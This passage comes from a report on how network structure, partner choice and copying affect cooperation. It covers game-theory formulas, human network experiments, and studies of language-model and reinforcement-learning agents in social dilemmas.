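Fotouhi and colleagues also joined fully connected groups, which favour spite on their own. A single link between two large groups of n agents makes cooperation possible, but the critical ratio is roughly n², or 400 for groups of 20. Adding a chain of two go-betweens to the link lowers the ratio to about 4n, or 80. For a ring of L groups, the ratio is about nL/(L − 2), which is 25 for ten groups of 20. These are large improvements, but few real acts of help have a benefit 25 times their cost.

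An orchestrator and its workers are linked in a star, but the theorem's finding that stars can't favour cooperation applies to them only if the agents help one another at a loss to themselves along those links and also copy one another along them. An orchestrator usually assigns work instead, and its workers often have no scores of their own to compete with.

A randomly chosen network seems quite likely to be useless for cooperation. Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio of every connected network with up to seven agents. Of the 853 networks with exactly seven, 400 could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough. So could 71 per cent of the 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents that they generated. In all of the random networks that could favour cooperation, the critical ratio was above the average number of neighbours. Large joined stars are an exception,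 because their ratio approaches 3/2 although their agents have two neighbours on average. The average is also only a rough guide, since some six-agent networks have identical lists of degrees but different critical ratios. A designer should therefore calculate the ratio for the actual network.

### Where the advice fails

The most serious limit is that the results depend on how behaviour spreads. Under birth-death updating, an agent is first chosen from the whole population to be copied, with a preference for high scores, and the copy then replaces a random neighbour. Chen and colleagues proved that no regular network favours cooperation under this rule, whatever the starting arrangement. A cooperator in this model competes directly with the neighbours it has just helped.

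It also matters who can copy whom. The results above use one network for both dealing and copying, but real agents may deal with a few partners and copy different agents. Allen and colleagues give a version of their formula with two separate networks. If any agent can copy any other, this formula gives −(N − 1) for any interaction network, the same value as for a fully connected group, so a sparse interaction network does not help cooperation.

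This could easily happen with AI agents. If a platform publishes a ranking and owners switch to the top-ranked agent, successful behaviour spreads across the whole system at once. To get the benefit of few neighbours, an operator would also have to limit copying to neighbours, and it may have little control over that.

The advice carries over to some other games. In a two-player version of the earlier stag hunt, with the same payoffs of 12 and 20, weak selection favours hare in a large group where everyone meets everyone. On a large regular network, the general condition from Allen and colleagues implies that weak selection favours stag if each agent has fewer than five neighbours.

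The snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift, is less promising. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, so the best choice is the opposite of the other driver's. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in this game. A likely reason is that agents copy their neighbours and end up next to others making the same choice, when they would do better next to agents making the opposite one. Congestion games may well have the same problem.

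On uneven networks, the critical ratio also depends on whether each agent's payoffs are averaged or totalled over its neighbours. The joined-star results use averages, so a hub that helps 100 leaves bears the same cost in the model as a leaf that helps one hub. With totals, the hub bears 100 times the cost but may also receive 100 times as much. The critical ratio for two large stars joined at their hubs is then close to 1 instead of 5/2. A designer should therefore find out whether agents in the system copy those with high totals or those with high averages. On regular networks, averages and totals give the same critical ratio.

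A network with a higher critical ratio can still be better for cooperation. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, compare two networks of 50 agents. At b = 10 and c = 1, the one with the higher critical ratio gives a lone cooperator the larger boost. The boost has the form δ(bY − cX), where X and Y depend on the network. The critical ratio, X/Y, is only the value of b/c at which the boost turns positive, so it doesn't determine how large the boost is. Suppose that X is 2 and Y is 1 on one network, and that X is 9 and Y is 3 on another. The first has the lower critical ratio, 2 against 3, but with the same b and c its boost is 8δ, compared with 21δ for the second.

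The boost can also be tiny. On a regular network, a lone cooperator takes over with probability

1/N + (δ/2N) [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)].

With 100 agents, four neighbours each, b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, the chance that a lone cooperator takes over the network rises from 1 per cent to about 1.07 per cent. The ratio b/c is more than twice what the network needs to favour cooperation, but the lone cooperator still nearly always disappears. To make cooperation likely, and not just more likely than chance, a designer will need stronger selection, more cooperators at the start, or some other support.

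Finally, the model is a poor guide to collusion because its agents have no memory and so can't retaliate or reward. For two agents, it predicts that payoffs make no difference, because whichever agent leaves first, the other takes over. But the German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins most clearly in markets with only two stations. A regulator who relied on the formula might think a small closed market safe from collusion, when sellers who can watch and respond to each other's prices may find it easiest to keep prices high there.

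## Fixed or changeable partners: experiments with people

The formulas for networks assume that agents copy neighbours who score well. People may behave differently, so researchers have put volunteers on artificial networks, paid them according to their scores and counted how often they cooperated. In most of these experiments, players chose each round whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to every neighbour. Cooperation usually declined when players had to keep the same neighbours, and usually stayed higher when they could choose new ones.

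### Large networks with fixed partners

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students on a square grid where each had eight neighbours. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10 cents, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned. They played 47 rounds with the same neighbours, then 60 rounds in which the computer reshuffled everyone after each round, and finally 58 rounds on a new fixed grid.

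Cooperation began above 50 per cent and fell for about 25 rounds before it levelled off. When neighbours were reshuffled, it stayed at around 20 per cent. When fixed neighbours returned, it started at 32 per cent but soon dropped back to roughly the same low level. Players apparently hoped at first that fixed partners would reward cooperation.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) used the same payoffs on two much larger networks. One was a grid of 625 people with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 people with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Many models had predicted that the uneven network would be especially good for cooperation. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent on both. A 2016 reanalysis of the data, *Balancing selfishness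 and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, puts the final level at about 35 per cent.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people kept the same neighbours, cooperation over all rounds averaged 36.8 per cent on the grid and 40.5 per cent on the uneven network. When the experimenters reshuffled neighbours every round, the averages were 29.2 and 32.2 per cent. This gap of about 8 points is only weak evidence that fixed partners increase cooperation, because the same people played the reshuffled rounds second, after their early optimism had worn off.

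The players' choices help explain why the network made so little difference. Grujić and colleagues checked whether players copied their best-scoring neighbour, as players do in many models, and found no more copying than expected by chance. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 players were conditional cooperators, meaning they cooperated more when their neighbours did. Another 41 always or mostly defected, and only 3 always or mostly cooperated.

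The researchers call these conditional cooperators "moody" because their response also depended on their own last move. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated, but those who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours did. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks. Their players could see how much each neighbour had earned but didn't use this information.

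Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, turned moody conditional cooperation into a model. If x is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the player cooperates with probability

- 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating, and
- 0.15 − 0.1x after defecting.

Suppose everybody follows this rule and 60 per cent cooperate at first. If each player's neighbours are typical of the group, the share that cooperates in the next round is 0.6 × 0.752 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 49 per cent. It then falls to 38, 31 and 26 per cent, and settles at about 21. The rule does not depend on the number of neighbours. The researchers simulated 10,000 players, including some who mostly cooperated or mostly defected. For any given mix of players, cooperation reached the same level on a grid, on a random network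 and on a network with a few highly connected hubs.

### Where a fixed network did help

In 2014, Rand, Nowak and colleagues argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that most earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs were too low for their networks. Grujić and colleagues did not use a donation game, but a general version of the b/c > k rule gives their game an equivalent b/c of 5.67, which is too low for a grid where each player has eight neighbours.

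Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online and placed them in groups of about 24, arranged in a ring, with two, four or six neighbours each. Cooperating cost a player 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, 4 or 6. After every round, players saw their neighbours' choices and scores. They played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Three of the nine combinations satisfied the rule: a ratio of 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with four.

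With these three combinations, cooperation dropped at first but showed no significant decline in the second half of the game. With the other six, it kept falling, even when the ratio exactly equalled k. When the researchers reshuffled the players every round, cooperation declined even with the same three combinations, so high payoffs alone cannot explain the result. A smaller laboratory experiment, with 109 Yale students, two neighbours and a ratio of 6, found the same contrast between fixed and reshuffled neighbours over 50 rounds.

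Cooperators also formed clusters when b/c exceeded k, as the models predict. They had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

### How both results can be right

The large 2012 experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its payoffs were also equivalent to b/c = 5.67, but players had four neighbours on the grid and an average of 3.13 on the uneven network. Under the rule, cooperation should have held on both.

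Both experiments showed people their neighbours' choices and payoffs, so what the players saw does not explain the difference. Missing information may explain why cooperation failed in some other experiments. Rand and colleagues point out that four earlier experiments did not show players what their neighbours earned, so players could not copy the neighbours who earned most. In another, by Kirchkamp and Nagel, players had to work out the payoffs as they went along, and cooperation failed even with four neighbours and a ratio of 5.

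The 2012 experiment was also less informative than its size suggests, because the researchers ran each network only once and so had two independent observations. The players were high-school students, who may have experimented more than adults, and random switching between cooperation and defection breaks up clusters of cooperators. In the 2014 experiment, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c exceeded k. At that rate, according to Rand and colleagues, the theory requires a b/c ratio of 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. The 2012 experiment's ratio of 5.67 leaves little margin if the students switched more often.

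The 2014 evidence also has gaps. Only one of the favourable combinations had four neighbours, and the researchers tested it with four groups for 15 rounds each. The 50-round result comes from people with two neighbours, and no combination with six neighbours satisfied the rule. The rule therefore has decent support for people with two fixed neighbours but much weaker support for people with four.

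Conditional cooperation could also reconcile the results. Your choice is half of what each neighbour responds to on a ring with two neighbours, but only an eighth on the grid with eight. Reciprocity should therefore work better when people have few neighbours. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, show mathematically that a rule much like b/c > k can arise without copying. Their agents reciprocate and plan several rounds ahead, and they need a higher b/c ratio on denser networks. However, a cooperator in the model can stop dealing with one exploiter and carry on with everyone else, which players in these two experiments could not do.

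Payoffs probably also affect how readily people give up on cooperation. In the 2014 experiment, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was k or lower, nearly three times as often as when b/c was above k. The simulations of moody players cannot capture this, because they take their probabilities from a single game. If higher benefits make people slower to give up, cooperation could decline in one game and remain stable in another with the same kind of player. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the results, although neither experiment tests it directly.

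Rand and colleagues also suggest that people may cooperate as long as they don't lose money by it. When b/c is greater than k, help from one neighbour covers the cost of helping all k of them. This explanation does not fit the 2012 game, where cooperation fell even though cooperators could never lose money.

### Letting people change partners

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared fixed links, random reshuffling, slow rewiring and quick rewiring. The game's benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2 and players had 3.25 neighbours on average, so in theory cooperation was unlikely to last on a fixed network. Cooperation declined on fixed and reshuffled networks, and also when players could rarely change their links. It stayed high only when they could change them often. Players tended to cut links to defectors and form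 new ones with cooperators.

Rand and colleagues cite experiments by Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) and by Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) as further evidence that people cooperate more when they can make and break ties. Wang and colleagues used payoffs equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2.2 on networks where people had five neighbours, conditions that again do not favour cooperation when partners are fixed.

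Rewiring helps because it lets people penalise one person without penalising their other neighbours. Suppose that b is 2, c is 1, and you have four neighbours, of whom three cooperate and one defects. If you defect in reply, all four lose 2 points each, and the three cooperators may then defect against all of their own neighbours. If you cut the link to the defector instead, only the defector loses 2 points. This also benefits you, because you keep the 1 point you were giving up to help the defector.

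With the same payoffs, a defector gains more when rewiring is slow. Two cooperators each earn 1 point a round from their link. If one defects, it earns 2 a round for as long as the other keeps cooperating. If the victim can cut the link after one round, the defector gains 1 extra point, then loses 1 for every later round it spends without a partner. If the victim must wait ten rounds, the defector gains 10 extra points and needs ten rounds without a partner to lose them. In a short game, slow rewiring may therefore hardly penalise defection.

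Links can also change too quickly. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested different speeds with 1,529 people in 90 networks and found that an intermediate speed worked best. When links changed too slowly, people kept many ties, even to defectors. Very quick changes probably work less well because defectors can replace lost partners almost at once.

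Letting people move without deliberately choosing their partners doesn't seem to help cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty spaces while they played. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating exploitation. Players also need to know whom to drop, and *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) reports that cooperation on changeable networks can suffer when information about others is costly.

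Changeable links also affect how behaviour spreads. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* that both cooperation and selfishness spread from neighbour to neighbour when networks were fairly fixed. On more changeable networks only selfishness spread, but people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, possibly because they wanted to attract and keep partners.

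These experiments may overstate how useful rewiring would be among software agents. The players usually had to treat all neighbours alike, while many software agents can help one partner and refuse another. Such an agent can punish a defector by refusing to help it alone, so it may not need to cut the link.

### Letting a third party propose links

An operator can suggest better partners instead of waiting for players to find them. Shirado and Christakis (2020) placed cooperative bots in human groups to rearrange the links, so that cooperators ended up connected to one another. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, compared a rule based on that work with a planner that learned its own policy.

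They recruited people online to play for real money in groups of 16, over 15 rounds. The ratio b/c was 2. In each round, the planner used the network and everybody's last choice to recommend links to add or remove, and the players could accept or refuse. In the clustering groups, a fixed rule recommended separating defectors from cooperators and linking cooperators to each other, plus a few random changes. In the random groups, the computer picked 30 per cent of all possible links at random each round and recommended removing those that existed and adding those that didn't.

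Cooperation started at 69.5 per cent on average across the four conditions. By the last round it had changed as follows:

| Who proposed links | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed links) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering rule | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the trained planner raised cooperation above its starting level. Its groups also earned more than the others and shared the earnings quite equally.

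The planner was a neural network that learned by trial and error over up to 50 million rounds of simulated play. The simulated players were modeled on the behavior of real people in the other conditions. The planner nearly always recommended links between two cooperators, and it recommended cutting every link between two defectors. Early in the game it recommended many links between cooperators and defectors, but later it recommended cutting more of them. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 per round in the last four.

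This policy produced a core of well-connected cooperators, with many defectors at the edge. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. The clustering rule, by contrast, tended to leave defectors connected to each other.

To test whether the policy they had described explained the effect, McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple "encouragement" rule that used only the two players' last choices and the round number. The rule recommended removing a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the neural network.

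They also ruled out the number of links as an explanation. Cooperation declined under a planner that produced about as many links as the trained one but ignored people's choices, and it fell steeply under another that connected people as densely as possible.

The reason the policy changes people's behaviour is less clear. Defectors in the trained planner's groups earned at least as much on average as cooperators throughout the game, so losing money cannot explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform also play a part. This is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the moody players on fixed grids, who rarely returned to cooperation even when their neighbours cooperated. Small neighbourhoods may be part of the explanation, because they make it cheaper for a defector to start cooperating.

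### What a designer can use

An operator that lets agents change partners should judge how quickly they can do so by the number of interactions between chances to change. A weekly chance to change suppliers is quick for firms that trade once a week but very slow for agents that trade every second. The experiments suggest that victims need to be able to leave before defectors have gained much, and that defectors shouldn't be able to replace them immediately. The best speed depends on the payoffs and on how long agents expect to interact, so a designer can't copy one from the experiments.

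If the operator can recommend partners, it can probably start with a simple rule. The encouragement rule is much easier to inspect than a neural network, and in these groups it worked just as well. But it relies on the operator seeing everyone's choices, and on participants responding to generous treatment as these people did. An operator with different participants would have to retest the rule and perhaps refit the probabilities. McKee and colleagues also ask who should direct such a planner. The same kind of planner could just as easily strengthen ties between colluding sellers.

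Excluding a player can reduce the whole group's earnings. With b = 2 and c = 1, a link between two cooperators produces 2 points a round. Excluding one player from a fully connected group of 16 removes 15 links, so the group loses up to 30 points a round if that player would have cooperated from then on. An excluded player also has no chance to show that it has changed, which matters if the original defection was a mistake. A designer can reduce both problems by leaving defectors a few links to cooperators, or by restoring links after a while.

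The encouraging approach risks rewarding defection, because defectors earned at least as much as cooperators under the trained planner. A participant who cared only about their score could have learned to defect and accept the generous treatment. Most people did not do this in 15 rounds, but software agents might over thousands of rounds.

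## Whether language-model and learning agents respond to network structure

People kept cooperating on a fixed ring when they had few neighbours and the benefits of cooperating were high, and they cooperated more when they could drop partners. It is less clear that AI agents respond usefully to their interaction network. In most experiments with language models, changing the model or its instructions affected cooperation more than changing the network did. Programs that learn by trial and error respond more strongly to the network, but they work differently from the language-model agents that companies deploy.

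### Language models with fixed partners

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat Rand and colleagues' 2014 ring experiment. They told the models to pretend to be human, adapted the original instructions, and ran each condition five times with 8 or 25 agents. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the number of neighbours or the benefit-to-cost ratio. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, GPT-4 cooperated less on a fixed ring than when it met other agents at random, whereas people in the 2014 experiment had cooperated more on the fixed ring.

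GPT-4 tended to cooperate more when b/c was at least k, which is close to the rule for people, but it may have responded to the stakes and not to the network, because changing b/c or k also changes the payoffs in the prompt. The comparison between fixed and random partners is more informative because it keeps the payoffs the same, and the fixed ring did worse in that comparison. Both models are now more than three years old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

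Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, putting nine open-weight models on the same 625-player grid that researchers had used with people in 2012. Agents saw their neighbours' last choices and earnings. The prompts called the two moves green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma from their training data.

The choice of model made a large difference on the grid. Qwen3 32B cooperated most, and versions of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment training behaved differently from the originals. The researchers then continued with Llama 4, because its cooperation on the grid was closest to that of people, and added the uneven network of 604 players. Average cooperation was as follows:

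| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Grid, reshuffled every round | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Uneven, same neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Uneven, reshuffled every round | 32.2% | 36.1% |

When agents kept the same neighbours, cooperation was about 5 points higher on the grid and about 5 points lower on the uneven network, so fixed partners had no consistent benefit for Llama 4. Like people, the model cooperated at similar levels on the two fixed networks. But in most conditions, its agents responded more strongly than people did to the number of neighbours who had cooperated. The agents also differed less from one another. On the fixed grid, the standard deviation of their individual cooperation rates was 7 points, compared with 17 for people.

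Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, reports a clearer effect of the network. Each of 50 agents had a personality from the Myers-Briggs test and chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a very small model. The four networks had about four neighbours per agent. One was regular, two were small-world networks (mostly local links plus some long-range shortcuts), and one had a few highly connected hubs. The table gives the share of links on which both agents cooperated, over 20 rounds.

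| Network | Llama 3.2 (three runs) | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 48%, 65%, 52% | 14% | 6% |
| Few shortcuts | 46%, 63%, 51% | 14% | 6% |
| Many shortcuts | 37%, 58%, 48% | 13% | 5% |
| Hubs | 42%, 55%, 46% | 18% | 6% |

The regular network did best in all three runs with Llama 3.2, and again with 100 and 300 agents, so network structure may have a real, though small, effect. Results on the regular network varied by 17 points between runs, while the best and worst networks within a run were at most 11 points apart. Switching to Gemma or Qwen changed the results far more than repeating the run or changing the network, and with Gemma the network with hubs did best.

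In Qiu's measurements, the regular network had the most cooperation but the least clustering of the four. Two neighbours of the same agent were linked only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in the network with a few shortcuts. This makes it hard to accept Qiu's explanation that tight local clusters protect cooperators and that shortcuts let defectors reach them.

The agents' cooperation depended more on what they read about their neighbours. Each prompt stated what share of the agent's neighbours had cooperated in the last round and which choice most of them had made. When Qiu removed this information, cooperation fell from about 45 to about 25 per cent. Removing the agent's history with its current partner made little difference. This suggests that the agents followed their neighbours' behaviour and did little to reward or punish individual partners.

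The position of particular agents also mattered. When Qiu gave the five best-connected agents, or hubs, a warm, sociable personality, cooperation was between 55 and 70 per cent in the three runs. When the same agents had a commanding, efficiency-minded personality, it was between 28 and 37 per cent. Part of this gap arises because hubs take part in many of the links being counted. Still, operators of systems with hubs should probably worry more about which agents fill those positions than about the exact pattern of the other links.

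### Language models that can change partners

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that could add and drop links. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. In groups with two copies each of Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, cooperation averaged 66 per cent when the agents started on a small-world network, 70 per cent on a network with hubs and 76 per cent on a random network.

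The researchers attribute the result to the random structure, but the networks also differed in how many neighbours agents had, which could explain the whole result. Agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network, 3.5 on the network with hubs and 2.5 on the random one.

The rules of the game make this more likely, because an agent that couldn't afford to cooperate had to defect. Cooperating with six neighbours costs an agent 30 cents a round, so if nobody helps it, it can cooperate for only three rounds on its dollar. With two neighbours, it can cooperate for ten. In a group with some defectors, a dense network would therefore lower cooperation even if no agent changed its mind about cooperating.

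The model again made a larger difference than the network. In groups of identical agents, Mistral always cooperated, while Phi-3 cooperated between 32 and 43 per cent of the time. Cooperation also varied with the instructions. It was 65 per cent when they were neutral, 93 per cent when agents were told to maximise society's wealth and, oddly, 89 per cent when agents were told to maximise their own. Every condition allowed rewiring, so the experiment can't show whether rewiring helps.

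### Agents that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that brought it higher rewards. Unlike an agent in the evolutionary models, it doesn't copy other agents or need information about its neighbours' rewards.

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 such agents on each of 300 networks. In every interaction, an agent met a random neighbour, saw that neighbour's last move and chose whether to cooperate. The ratio b/c was 5. After 100,000 rounds, the researchers measured how often both agents in a pair defected.

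Agents cooperated less in dense networks. In networks where every possible link had the same probability of existing, most runs ended with everyone defecting when that probability was above 0.2, which gives each agent more than about six neighbours. Agents also cooperated less when they were only a few steps apart. In networks with hubs, mutual defection often passed 80 per cent when the average distance between two agents was under 2.5 steps, but stayed below 60 per cent when it was more than three.

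Dense networks usually have short distances too, so these results can't separate the effect of density from that of distance. The small-world networks give a better comparison, because they all began with four links per agent. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent when the average distance was above 3.5 steps, and it passed 90 per cent in some networks where shortcuts had brought the average below 3. But shortcuts also break up clusters, so either the shorter distances or the loss of clustering could be responsible. The critical ratio for a lone cooperator doesn't depend on distance or clustering in the evolutionary formula for regular networks, so these learners seem to respond to features that are not in the formula.

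In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies* (2007), agents used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to decide which strategy to adopt. This improved and stabilised cooperation on various small-world networks, so shortcuts don't necessarily harm cooperation among agents that learn.

The evidence for partner choice is more consistent. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents that chose their partners learned to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes, while randomly paired agents soon learned to defect and kept defecting. Son and colleagues also found that partner choice encourages mutual cooperation, and they suggest that it does so by narrowing the range of opponents each agent faces. This might also explain why sparse networks did better. The benefit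 depended on what agents could see, since identifying opponents reduced cooperation when agents saw only one past move.

In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two agents learned both whether to cooperate and whether to keep their link. The experimenters held some of one agent's behaviour fixed to see what the other learned from it. The option to cut the link encouraged mutual cooperation even when one agent always offered to cooperate, which would normally invite exploitation. Ostracism was not enough by itself, because an agent that cut off defectors also had to give its partner a reason to keep the link.

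*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that partner selection promotes cooperation under some well-known rules for keeping and leaving partners. But a population that starts out uncooperative can become cooperative only if its agents differ from one another, because an agent gains nothing by switching partners if they all defect equally often. If an operator fills a marketplace with copies of one model under one prompt, the agents may vary too little for partner selection to produce cooperation. Llama 4's unusually uniform behaviour on the grid suggests this is a practical concern.

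### Why evolutionary results may not transfer

In the evolutionary models, a network affects cooperation only because agents copy high-scoring neighbours. A deployed language model normally keeps the same weights (the numbers set in training) between rounds, so a cooperative neighbour's higher earnings don't by themselves make it more cooperative. It may change its behaviour if its prompt or history mentions those earnings, but then the result depends on how the model responds to that text.

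The interaction network affects a language-model agent mainly by changing what it reads. If an agent's chance of cooperating rises in a straight line with the share of its neighbours who cooperated, and its neighbours are typical of the group, the number of neighbours makes no difference on average. The number does matter if the agent cooperates only when most of its neighbours did. If 60 per cent of all agents cooperated in the last round, an agent with three random neighbours sees a cooperative majority 65 per cent of the time, and an agent with fifteen sees one 79 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent cooperated, the figures are 35 and 21 per cent. Under this rule, extra neighbours would strengthen whichever behaviour was already more common, whereas b/c > k implies that they make cooperation harder to sustain.

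*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how commercial models respond. Six agents each received 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, they risked losing everything they had kept. The researchers tested five models (Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and varied the risk of this loss from zero to certainty.

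Incentives had little effect on how much the models contributed. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share, about 20 units, at every risk above zero, although a group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below one half. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. In that case, Claude Haiku contributed 20.9 units, 18.0 when the researchers made the wording more neutral, and only 0.3 when they also told it that only its own final payoff mattered. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

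When one model played with five programs that followed fixed rules, partner type explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models paid. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent. A layout that changes an agent's partners could therefore well change its behaviour, but not always as a designer would expect, since Qwen, for instance, paid more when its partners paid nothing.

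The mix of models in a group also mattered a great deal. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. All six agents affect one another in this game, so the result doesn't show how agents behave in sparse networks. None of the other language-model experiments varied the interaction network with current commercial models either. Most used small or old models, and more capable agents that plan ahead could respond differently to network structure.

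### When agents do get copied

Evolutionary results become more relevant if people or software replace weak agents with copies of successful ones. An owner can switch to an agent with a better trading record, and a company can give its worst-performing agents the prompt of its best one. A developer can train the next version of a model on the previous version's most profitable runs. In Project Deal, owners with the larger model got better prices, which might lead others to switch.

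*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that such replacement can change a population even when no agent learns. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different prompts solved arithmetic problems for pay. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a prompt reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and didn't know how the market paid them. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in 25 rounds when the market fined wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent when it charged for the amount of text and didn't fine errors.

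This experiment involved neither a network nor cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier study of cooperation by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which agents played a giving game. The better-scoring half survived each generation, and new agents received advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. *CoopEval* (2026) simulated selection between models instead of prompts. In one mixed population that shifted towards better performers, GPT-4o and two other models eventually died out.

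The network formulas can apply to such a system only if a copied agent behaves the same way in its new position. The rigidity that Huynh and colleagues found makes this more plausible. An agent that contributes an equal share almost regardless of the stakes follows a poor strategy, but a copy of it will probably do the same. An agent that adjusts strongly to its partners may cooperate in one neighbourhood and defect in the next, so copying it doesn't reliably spread cooperation.

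Copying would also have to be local, and it isn't when owners choose from a public ranking. Pilgrim and colleagues copied from the best agents in the whole population, which seems closer to what owners would do than copying from trading partners.

Whom agents compare themselves with can matter a great deal. Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from their games to simulate which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. In a population of only six, every agent competes with members of its own group. Whoever contributes less always keeps more, so selection favoured Qwen. When the risk was 90 per cent, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time after selection, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random.

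In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, probably because an agent whose low payments make its own group fail now competes with agents from groups that succeeded. The change came at a population of seven or eight. However, population size affects the whole copying process, not only who competes with whom. These results also disappeared under weak selection, the condition under which the network formulas are exact. An operator therefore can't combine the two sets of results without knowing how strongly owners react to differences in earnings.

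The score that owners respond to would need to include the benefits of cooperation. If owners compare agents only on fees or speed, a cooperative agent gets no credit for the help its neighbours give in return. Pilgrim and colleagues observed a collapse in accuracy in a market that paid the same for right and wrong answers, where shorter answers were cheaper but happened to be worse. Cooperation could decline in the same way if cooperative agents cost more to run.

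Finally, there would have to be enough time for a behaviour to spread. If scores make no difference and any of 100 agents can copy any other, a behaviour that starts with one agent and eventually takes over needs about 10,000 replacements on average, or 100 per agent. If owners reconsider their choice once a week, that takes about two years, and new models would probably have replaced the whole population by then. Spread generally takes longer on sparse networks. Strong selection can speed it up, but also takes the system further from the conditions that the formulas assume.

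An operator that runs every agent could meet all these conditions by having each weak agent copy the prompt of a successful neighbour, but it would be simpler to give every agent a cooperative prompt and test whether it works. The evolutionary theory would be most useful on open platforms, where owners choose their own agents, but the operator has the least control there over who copies whom.

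## Choosing what agents may see of one another

An operator can often control what its agents see of one another even when it can't control who deals with whom or whose agents get copied. For example, a marketplace can publish every seller's record, show each seller a few from comparable sellers, or publish nothing. These choices don't change an agent's payoffs or trading partners, but they may change how it behaves.

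### An experiment with observation links

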